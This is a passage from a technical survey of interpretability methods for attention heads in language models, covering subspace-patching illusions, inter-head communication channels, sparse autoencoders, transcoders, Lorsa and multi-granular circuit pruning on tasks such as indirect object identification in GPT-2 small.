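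The calculation is right, but it depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. The same calculation for the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ keeps 40%, which is more than the good direction keeps. If the experimenter rescales the vectors to unit length, as a patch along a direction normally requires, both recover the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to worsen the result for $(0, 0, 1)$. This network has a single output, so the readable part of any direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$ and the test can't distinguish between directions. The test is far more informative in GPT-2 small, where the readable part of the MLP's space can have 768 dimensions.

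A deeper point is that the network has more than one correct description. Splitting the hidden space along three perpendicular directions and patching each from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives:

| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | +4 |
| $(1, -1, 0)$ | −4 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +4 |
| All three together | +4 |

Wu and colleagues read the toy example as a network that computes $x - x + x$ and so copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the example allows this reading, and that the MLP in GPT-2 small could likewise contain two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel, but they find this unlikely for the MLP. They argue that every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights, should contain such a direction, and that it would be strange if all of them took part in the task only to cancel themselves out. Their reading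 of the MLP result seems better, though the argument rests on plausibility. Cancellation is a more serious possibility for heads, because some real heads work against each other.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure a patch's effect. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve a tiny logit difference, for instance by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing behaviour. But on IOI, removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers the typical odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change for one component.

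Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction for name position on each head of layer 8 separately. Every head scored 0%, compared with 70% for the residual stream after that layer. Leaving heads 8.6 and 8.10 out of the combined output lowered the score most, but those two together still scored below 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across many heads. Some of it surely is, but a head can also score 0% when patching it has a large effect. If patching a head lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0 on every prompt, the correct name would still have the higher logit and the head would score 0%, so the change in logit difference is a more useful measure for a single head.

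One of their criticisms, about a second experiment on factual recall, is plainly right. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction fitted to one pair may do no more than swap those two answers. DAS needs many training pairs, and different pairs for testing.

### When a part does more than the whole

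DAS directions often have larger effects than the whole activation, as the residual stream direction did on IOI. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure and $\Delta = h' - h$. To first order, patching the subspace $P$ has the effect $w^\top P P^\top \Delta$, and if $P_1, P_2, \dots$ divide the whole space into perpendicular parts, then

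$$\sum_r w^\top P_r P_r^\top \Delta = w^\top \Delta$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the IOI experiment, patching the subspace has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole MLP activation has an effect of −8%, so the rest of the activation would have to contribute about −55 percentage points.

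How much DAS exploits this depends on the training objective. The standard cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows. On a film review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last state before the output, the learned direction had three times the effect of replacing the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising it, which removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, DAS with the standard loss also found effects where whole-state patching had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention.

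Whole-state patching is therefore a good reference, but heads with several roles complicate the comparison. In head 7.5, patching the name role alone has ten times the effect of patching the whole head, which is correct because the opener role has an opposing effect. A larger effect than that of the whole head can mean that the analyst has isolated one of two opposing roles or that DAS has exaggerated a single one. The analyst can distinguish these cases by examining the rest of the head's output. If it contains a real second role, patching that role should have the opposite effect, and the role should have a recognisable function on other prompts.

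### Checking a subspace patch

The exchange and the work since suggest several checks for a direction in a head's output:

1. **Patch the whole output and the remainder.** If the direction's effect is larger than the whole head's, find out what pushes back.
2. **Remove what later components can't read.** If the direction is supposed to act on the name movers' queries, keep only the part that their query matrices pass on, rescale it to unit length, and patch again. The effect should stay about the same.
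3. **Look at normal runs.** The readable part should already differ between the two kinds of prompt. If only the unreadable part does, the patch is probably waking a dormant direction.
4. **Use controls.** Train on many pairs and test on new names and templates. Compare the result with random directions, and with DAS on a model in which the component has random weights.
5. **Test the other role.** A patch for the name role of head 10.2 should leave its digit copying alone. This is the check that bears directly on whether the patch has separated two roles, and the IOI prompts can't supply it.

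It also helps to measure how unusual the patched activation is, since interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation from the mean $\mu$ by how much activations normally vary in that direction:

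$$D = \sqrt{(\tilde{h} - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde{h} - \mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations from normal runs. The library flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the prompts. The distance threshold should be chosen carefully, because typical points from a 64-dimensional normal distribution lie about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ from the mean. It is safer to base it on the distances of activations from normal runs that were not used to fit $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

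Another approach is to choose subspaces that vary almost independently of each other. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that values from two prompts can then be combined without producing an unusual state. It also argues that its method is less prone to the illusion because it never optimises the effect of a patch.

### Low-dimensional channels between heads

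If heads really do communicate along a few directions, those directions should be visible in the weights, with no need to optimise a patch. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested this on the IOI circuit. They began with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how strongly what one head writes overlaps with what a later head reads:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

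Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a link through queries, $W_1$ is the earlier head's $W_O W_V$ and $W_2$ is the later head's $W_Q^\top W_K$, ordered so that the first feeds into the second. The score between whole heads in GPT-2 small was mostly noise, and known pairs from the circuit didn't stand out, so they split each head into its singular components and scored each separately.

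The links between heads were clear in the scores of individual components. One component of the S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with the name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and the duplicate token head 3.0 reached the S-inhibition heads through two components. The researchers also tested the link through keys from previous token heads to induction heads, but found no comparable channel.

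To check that the model uses these channels, they deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more attention head 9.9 gave to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the dominant component of one S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, which is sizeable given that there are four such heads with 64 components each. For head 7.3, the deletion had little effect.

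Replacing the output of head 8.10 with points along its component's output direction changed which name head 9.9 avoided. Moving one way along this line made it avoid the first name and moving the other way the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. So the channel carries a position and no information about the names themselves. Patching the inhibition channel between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and flipped 35% of predictions. The directions were taken from the model's weights, not found by a training process that could have selected a dormant direction. This makes the result better evidence than a DAS direction of the same strength.

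The channels also matter outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, followed by a shuffled copy with one object missing, and had it name the missing object. Setting three inhibition components according to the missing object's position in the first list raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Longer lists had to fit more positions into the same three dimensions, and control became less precise at around nine or ten objects. On ordinary web text, the heads were mostly active in lists and other settings where repetition would be wrong. This suggests that the heads generally mark items to skip, and that IOI is one instance of this. That role would use only one or two of a head's 64 dimensions, leaving the rest available for unrelated roles, such as the reasoning phrases that Kissane and colleagues found for head 7.9.

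A newer measure compares whole subspaces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, take the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to and the one that a later head reads from. They then add up the squared cosines of the angles between the two:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The result is 64 for identical spaces and averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for random ones. Unlike the composition score, it ignores how strongly the weights scale each direction. It showed known IOI links more clearly, including the one from 8.10 to the name mover 9.6. But a single shared direction can add at most 1 to the sum, so a high value indicates broad overlap between two heads, and the measure could easily miss a narrow channel.

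### Circuits for single prompts

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for IOI, based on averages over many prompts. ACC++, a method published in February 2026 by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass, with no corrupted prompts. It explains one attention decision at a time. Because the residual stream at position $i$ is a sum of earlier outputs $o_m$, and the query-key matrix is a sum of singular terms, the score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

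$$\sum_m \sum_k \lambda_k\, (a_k \cdot o_m)(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term combines one earlier component $m$ with one singular direction $k$, and is a candidate signal. ACC++ then works as follows:

1. Start from the heads that directly raise the logit of the right answer, and pick a token that one of them attends to.
2. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax. A term that raises the scores of all tokens equally gets no credit.
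3. Remove the top candidates one at a time, recomputing the attention, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
4. Do the same for signals at the attended token, which enter through the keys.
5. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals.

The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average, and most signals used only one singular direction. This supports the idea of narrow channels, and the method used to find it doesn't start from known pairs of heads.

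Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts from 15 templates and both name orders, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They compared circuits at three levels of detail. The counts below are for GPT-2 small and include only edges into attention heads.

| Circuits compared by | Possible elements |
|---|---|
| Nodes (heads and MLPs) | 156 |
| Edges | 10,296 |
| Edges paired with a singular direction | 658,944 |

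The distance between two circuits was one minus the fraction of their combined elements that both circuits shared. Circuits from different kinds of prompt separated more clearly as the level of detail increased. Two prompts can use mostly the same heads while those heads exchange different signals, and this difference isn't visible when circuits are compared only by their nodes.

By this measure, IOI has no single circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B neither factor separated them sharply. A related result comes from mGPT, a multilingual model, where IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components but used partly language-specific signals.

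The two groups in GPT-2 small differ at head 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly", the indirect object, with a signal that an automatic labeller described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, the signals that identify it are instead more general cues about sentence structure.

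It is less certain how different these mechanisms are. The combined signals entering 9.9's query had a negative cosine similarity between the two groups. The inhibition channel in *Talking Heads* would produce opposite signals, since one end of the line means "avoid the first name" and the other means "avoid the second". So part of the difference could be one variable with two values. That can't explain all of it, because the signals at the attended name had a similarity near zero, which a change of sign wouldn't produce. Different inputs alone don't make a head polysemantic, and 9.9 has the same role in either case, which is to attend to the indirect object and copy it.

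ACC++ explains why heads attend where they do, but it has limits. When an MLP sends a signal, the trace stops at that MLP and doesn't show what caused the signal. ACC++ sets the threshold for attention by a rule of thumb. Language models write the labels for the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a label that distinguished their strongest examples from random text.

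## Splitting a head's output into learned features

Subspace patching usually starts from a signal the analyst already knows about. An SAE instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text before anyone picks a task, so it can also find roles nobody was looking for. Analysts can then use individual features, rather than the whole head, as nodes in the circuit.

### Features as nodes

The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, and used in their survey of its 144 heads, work on one layer at a time. Their input is the vector $z$, which joins the averaged values $r$ of the layer's 12 heads end to end and so has $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries. The SAE computes a strength $f_a$ for each feature $a$ and rebuilds $z$ from the features' directions $d_a$:

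$$f_a = \text{ReLU}(w_a \cdot z + c_a), \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_a f_a d_a + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_a f_a$$

and the second term keeps most features at zero on any given token. Most layers got a dictionary of 24,576 features, and layers 5 and 7 got twice as many.

Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs because a feature may be spread over several heads, and an SAE trained on a single head would capture only part of it. A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, illustrates the concern. Researchers fixed five artificial attention heads and trained a smaller number of heads to reproduce their combined effect. The resulting geometry strongly resembled superposition in neurons.

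They also took $z$ before the output matrix mixes the heads, which makes it possible to trace a feature back:

$$w_a \cdot z = \sum_h w_{a,h} \cdot r^h$$

Each term is one head's contribution. With the attention weights fixed, $r^h$ is a sum over earlier tokens, so the analyst can also see which tokens activated the feature.

The rebuilt vector is never perfect. To use features in a circuit, the analyst keeps the remainder $\varepsilon$ as a node of its own:

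$$z = \sum_a f_a d_a + b + \varepsilon$$

This sum is exact, so inserting it into the model changes nothing until the analyst ablates a term. Suppose the dictionary contains one feature for each role of the invented head 7.5. Ablating the name feature lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and ablating the opener feature raises it by 1.8, while ablating the whole head lowers it by 0.2. If the SAE never learned the opener feature, that role stays in $\varepsilon$, and ablating the error node raises the logit difference by 1.8. A large effect from the error node therefore suggests that the dictionary doesn't capture part of what the head does.

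### Reconstruction in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance survives when $\hat{z}$ replaces $z$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ its loss with the layer's attention output set to zero.

| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
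|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

The last column rests on 30 features per layer, so the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%.

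An SAE can score well on average and still do poorly on a particular task. The layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, but it noticeably lowered the logit difference on IOI prompts, as did the SAEs for layers 7 and 8. The layer 1 SAE did fine on IOI despite having one of the lowest scores in the table. The SAEs for the last layers raised the logit difference but moved the model's predictions far from normal, perhaps because they lack features for the negative name movers. Kissane and colleagues therefore couldn't trace a complete IOI circuit in features and concentrated on the middle layers.

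### The positional signal in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't determine what the signal encodes. It might be the name's place in the sentence or the distance between its two mentions. The second name in an IOI prompt also always follows "and", so the signal might encode whether the repeated name comes after that word. Patching whole heads between the two name orders can't separate these possibilities.

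Kissane and colleagues split layer 5's attention output at S2 (the subject's second mention) into features and an error term, then zero-ablated the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. The error term had little effect. In ordinary text, two of the three features respond to a repeated word that earlier came right before "and", and the third responds to one that came right after it.

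This suggested that the signal is the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared. The researchers tested the idea without SAEs, by noising the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with activations from changed prompts:

- **Three changes that preserve the side of "and".** They replaced all the names, added filler text at the start, and added more between the subject's two mentions. The model kept 93% of its logit difference.
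- **One change to "and" itself.** They replaced it with "alongside" and left everything else alone. The model kept only 43%.

On this scale, 0% is the result of zero-ablating the same outputs. Five other replacements for "and" kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

The comparison is convincing evidence that "and" matters far more than absolute position or distance. Kissane and colleagues go further, saying that the signal depends only on the side of "and". The 43% that survived could reflect another cue, such as the order of the names, though "alongside" may instead work as a weak substitute for "and". The zero-ablation baseline probably makes both percentages look high, because the layers' output on a changed prompt still includes whatever they write on every prompt.

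Features also complicate the label "S-inhibition". Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through the S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name mover 9.9. They then split 9.9's attention score for the second name into contributions from pairs of features, much as QK attributions do. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the score over 100 prompts, compared with about 15% for all terms involving an error.

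These pairs lower the attention to the second name when it is the subject, as expected from the label. When the subject comes first, they raise the attention to the second name, which is now the indirect object, so head 8.6 partly promotes the right answer. A single role could explain both effects if the head sends one signal about the name after "and", with a sign that depends on which name was repeated.

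### Two induction heads that looked redundant

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. Researchers often measure induction on repeated strings of random tokens, where most positions have several matching tokens before them. Both heads score high on this kind of test.

But the test on edited passages had shown that 5.1 needs at least two matching tokens in a row, while 5.5 needs only one. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this difference in three more ways:

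- On random text with matches of controlled length, 5.1's average attention to the predicted token rose from below 0.3 for one matching token to above 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5 was already at about 0.7 with one.
- The direct contribution of 5.1 to the right token's logit also rose sharply with longer matches, while that of 5.5 stayed fairly constant.
- In a sample of training text, most of 5.1's strong attention fell on long matches and most of 5.5's on short ones.

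One whole-head label had covered two different rules. The heads still overlap on long matches, where one could partly stand in for the other.

SAEs trained on a head's inputs have been less informative. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a two-week project that trained SAEs on the queries and keys of single heads and found no clear difference between GPT-2 small's induction heads. This is weak evidence that the heads are alike, because the reconstruction for head 5.1 was poor. On the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the head gave "urs" 63% of its attention with the original vectors but only 13% with the reconstructed ones. The example also tests the two-token rule. Only "D" matches exactly, so "Mr" may count as an approximate match for "Mrs" in 5.1.

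### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, which makes it hard to say how good an SAE is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference for IOI from three properties of each prompt $p$: the indirect object, the subject, and which name comes first. They approximated an activation as

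$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts and each $u$ is the feature for that prompt's value of the property. The feature for "Mary" as indirect object, for example, is the average activation on prompts with that answer, minus $\bar{a}$. The dictionary needs labels but no training.

They compared these dictionaries with SAEs at several points in the circuit, such as the S-inhibition heads' values and the name movers' queries, using three tests:

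1. **Sufficiency.** Replace the activations with their reconstructions and see how much of the logit difference survives.
2. **Necessity.** Keep only the average and the part that the reconstruction misses, and see whether performance falls as far as it does under mean ablation.
3. **Control.** Change one property by removing one feature and adding another. Check whether the model now predicts the same token as it does with an activation from a real prompt with that change.

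An SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could pass the third test trivially, because swapping one feature would overwrite everything. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Standard SAEs trained only on IOI prompts did well on sufficiency and necessity, but those trained on web text did not. Both were markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries on control. Two newer designs came close: gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and top-K SAEs, which keep only the $K$ strongest features (here, three). These designs did best when the researchers chose features by how well they could be used to edit the activation, whether or not the features had a clear meaning.

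The result is less encouraging for heads with several roles. The good control results come from SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, which can't reveal a role that those prompts never use. The SAEs trained on web text could in principle reveal other roles, but they did worst. In the experiments, SAEs also tended to learn features with large magnitudes first, so they may miss a head's weaker role.

The supervised dictionary also cannot show whether the model tracks the order of the names or which side of "and" a name is on. Its position feature is an average over prompts with one name order, and that average would be the same in either case.

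### Multitoken transcoders

An SAE feature describes what the heads have written at a position. It doesn't include a rule for carrying information there from earlier tokens, and the heads behind it can vary from prompt to prompt. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described some preliminary work at Anthropic on a model that learns the content and the movement together, the multitoken transcoder. It predicts an attention layer's output from its input in three steps:

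1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each earlier token $j$ and computes a strength $e_a(j)$ for every feature $a$.
2. Each feature mixes the attention patterns of the original heads with its own fixed weights $\ell_{a,h}$, and moves its strength along the resulting pattern.
3. A decoder writes the feature's direction $d_a$ at the destination $i$.

$$\text{output}_i \approx \sum_a d_a \sum_j \left( \sum_h \ell_{a,h} A^h_{ij} \right) e_a(j)$$

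An analyst can thus see where each feature moves information from and to. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer transformer. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and many of these features had nearly identical weights $\ell_{a,h}$.

To test whether features really span heads, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, mixing patterns gives the model more freedom to fit, which could explain some of the gap. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language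 model.

Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns $A^h_{ij}$ from the original model. For head 7.5, they could separate the name "Mary" from the clause opener "John" at the source, but couldn't explain why the head split its attention equally between the two.

### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learn new attention patterns as well. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small units. Each unit $u$ reads along one direction $w_u$ and writes along another, $d_u$:

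$$s_u(i) = \sum_j A^{u}_{ij}\, (w_u \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i \approx \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} s_u(i)\, d_u$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest $s_u(i)$ write at position $i$. To save parameters, groups of units share one set of query and key weights and therefore one attention pattern.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
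| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

Learning new attention patterns reduced Lorsa's error only a little. In a test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its query and key weights from scratch, and 12.4% when it used the original model's weights.

Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 comparisons by an automatic labeller, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three, and tied in the other 15. The units also show some computations in more detail. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

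He and colleagues then traced each unit in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. For example, a unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Superposition across heads would produce this split, but so would two induction heads that each copy "you" without any superposition.

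Lorsa also learned separate units for acronyms and for succession, two of the four behaviours that Gould and colleagues reported for head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. But these units are in different layers of a smaller model, so they don't show that Lorsa would split head 12.0 correctly.

More than half of the units are inactive, and SAEs on attention outputs have the same problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs (2025)* links this problem to attention outputs varying mainly in a limited number of directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs had more dead features on activations that used fewer directions, and the paper proposes initializing the features within the directions in use. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of SAEs on the same layer, so agreement between the two methods isn't fully independent evidence.

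He and colleagues add induction units that work on characters instead of whole tokens in the 2026 conference version. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia now draws circuits for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa units as the attention nodes, as its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.

### One role, hundreds of features

SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa differ in how they treat attention, but each of their features writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that single-direction features split roles that need many directions. A copying head writes a different vector for every token it copies, so a dictionary of single directions needs a separate feature for each token or group of similar tokens.

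Using SAEs on a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that predicts "board" by induction. Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the feature's variance. They found 586 other features that belonged mainly to this head, and an automatic test classed 450 of them as induction for a particular token, compared with 3 of 500 control features. An analyst who counted each feature as a role would credit this one copying head with hundreds of roles, and would have to group the features to recover the single copying rule.

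Grouping learned features by role is not straightforward. Jermyn and colleagues clustered their features by which heads they use, expecting small clusters for narrow associations between tokens and large ones for copying. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad roles.

Luger and colleagues' other objection is that even when a method has isolated the right unit, the rule for where it attends is hard to put into words, because its attention score compares a query and a key over many dimensions. Shortening the vectors doesn't seem to solve this. Lorsa became much less accurate when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads'. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of single query and key directions. About a thousand induction features accounted for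 nearly all of the reconstruction, which remained poor however many features they added.

A better decomposition might let each unit have as many dimensions as its role requires. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a wide attention layer and a penalty on unnecessary dimensions. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train. Luger and colleagues suggest first trying the existing methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a good choice, since a successful method should find its three behaviours without splitting them into many pieces.

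### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into learned pieces, can also trace attention behaviours that span several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for behaviours such as attending to the previous token and moving information from the last syntactic boundary.

*Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* applies a version of the method to the IOI circuit and finds distinct parts inside head 8.6. Two of the head's value components respond to the repeated name, and they receive input from a "duplicate name" component of head 3.0 and a "name induction" component of head 5.5. Three of its output components strongly activate the query components that matter in the name mover, head 9.6. Another output component promotes female pronouns and contributes little to those queries, though the paper doesn't establish why. If that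 component doesn't affect the name mover, patching all of head 8.6 would replace an output that plays no part in this link of the circuit, along with the inhibition signal.

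## Choosing how fine the nodes should be

An analyst can divide a head into smaller nodes by token position, subspace or learned feature, or by treating its queries, keys and values separately. Smaller nodes can separate roles that a whole-head score mixes, but there are far more nodes to search. The search takes more computation and more prompts, and it can return many different circuits that pass the same test.

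### Counting the nodes

The table below shows the number of attention nodes in GPT-2 small for a 20-token prompt. The last column gives the number of node pairs, a rough upper limit on the connections between nodes.

| Node | Calculation | Nodes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 12 × 12 | 144 | 10,296 |
| Query, key or value of a head | 144 × 3 | 432 | 93,096 |
| Head at one position | 144 × 20 | 2,880 | 4.1 million |
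| Query, key or value at one position | 144 × 3 × 20 | 8,640 | 37 million |
| One dimension of a head | 144 × 64 | 9,216 | 42 million |
| One dimension at one position | 144 × 64 × 20 | 184,320 | 17 billion |

Learned features are harder to count. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs have 344,064 features across the 12 layers, but only about 192 are active on a typical token, so a 20-token prompt has around 3,800 active features.

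Exact patching needs one run per node. A single pair of prompts takes 144 runs when the nodes are whole heads and 184,320 when they are single dimensions at single positions. Gradient estimates avoid most of these runs, but the top candidates still need to be checked by patching.

More nodes also produce more false positives. Suppose noise pushes 1% of irrelevant nodes over the threshold. A sweep of 144 heads then gives one or two false positives, a sweep of 9,216 dimensions gives about 92, and splitting the dimensions by position gives about 1,840. A higher threshold removes many of these but also misses relevant nodes with small effects. Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise, but halving it takes about four times as many prompts.

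Finally, somebody has to interpret the result. One person can look through the attention patterns of 144 heads in a day or two. A single dimension doesn't even have its own attention pattern, because all 64 dimensions of a head share one. Nor does the architecture give these dimensions a fixed meaning. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O M^{-1})(M W_V)$$

so the same head can use entirely different axes. A role that lies along one axis in one version may be spread over all 64 in another. Splitting a head into its dimensions therefore separates two roles only if they happen to use different axes. Subspace patching and learned features don't have this problem because they look for directions.

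### Learning which nodes to keep

Instead of fixing one level in advance, an analyst can search several at once. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, attached learned gates to whole attention layers, whole MLPs, heads, single dimensions of heads, and MLP neurons. GPT-2 small needed 55,465 gates. Each gate $m_i$ mixes a node's clean and corrupted activations, like the masks on singular directions in *Beyond Components*. With the model's weights frozen, training minimises

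$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \max(0,\, c - \Delta) \Big] + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i > 0)$$

The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the model's. The second penalises a logit difference $\Delta$ below a chosen margin $c$. The third counts the gates expected to stay open, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. After the search, every gate becomes 0 or 1, and closing a head's gate also closes the gates of its dimensions.

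| Task | Heads kept | Dimensions kept within those heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 1,421 of 2,176 (65%) | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 1,246 of 2,048 (61%) | 98.4% |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 439 of 576 (76%) | 99.2% |

The search thus removed between a quarter and two fifths of the dimensions inside the heads it kept. Methods that treat heads as single nodes can't remove part of a head. On IOI, Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns gates on connections, kept 82 heads and so all 5,248 of their dimensions. Its accuracy was 95.2%, nearly the same as the search's.

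However, the smaller circuit's predictions were further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Comparing sizes by node count also favours the new method, because a node counted as part of an Edge Pruning circuit even if few of its edges remained. If all the remaining nodes in the new IOI circuit are assumed to be linked, it had slightly more edges than the Edge Pruning circuit (6.3% of all edges, compared with 5.2%).

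Haider and colleagues' search took about 6 minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and 33 GB. They could also run their search on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

The masks identify what one task needs, along axes that are partly arbitrary. They don't show whether the removed dimensions serve another role or which of the remaining nodes communicate. Unlike the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the IOI result has no heads from layers 2, 4 or 8, which contain both of that circuit's previous token heads and two of its four S-inhibition heads.

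### Node and neuron level in CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that lets users choose the level of detail. It includes 13 search methods, six of which the developers have tested on several model families. At node level, each head or MLP gets one score. At neuron level, each channel of a head's output and each MLP neuron gets its own score. ACDC runs only at node level because it tests connections between whole components.

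They compared the two levels on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, using EAP and EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Each circuit kept 70% of the available units. In the table, 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts.

| Method | Level | Units kept | Rest corrupted | Rest set to zero | Time |
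|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Node | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 82 s |
| EAP | Neuron | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 | 77 s |
| EAP-IG | Node | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 140 s |
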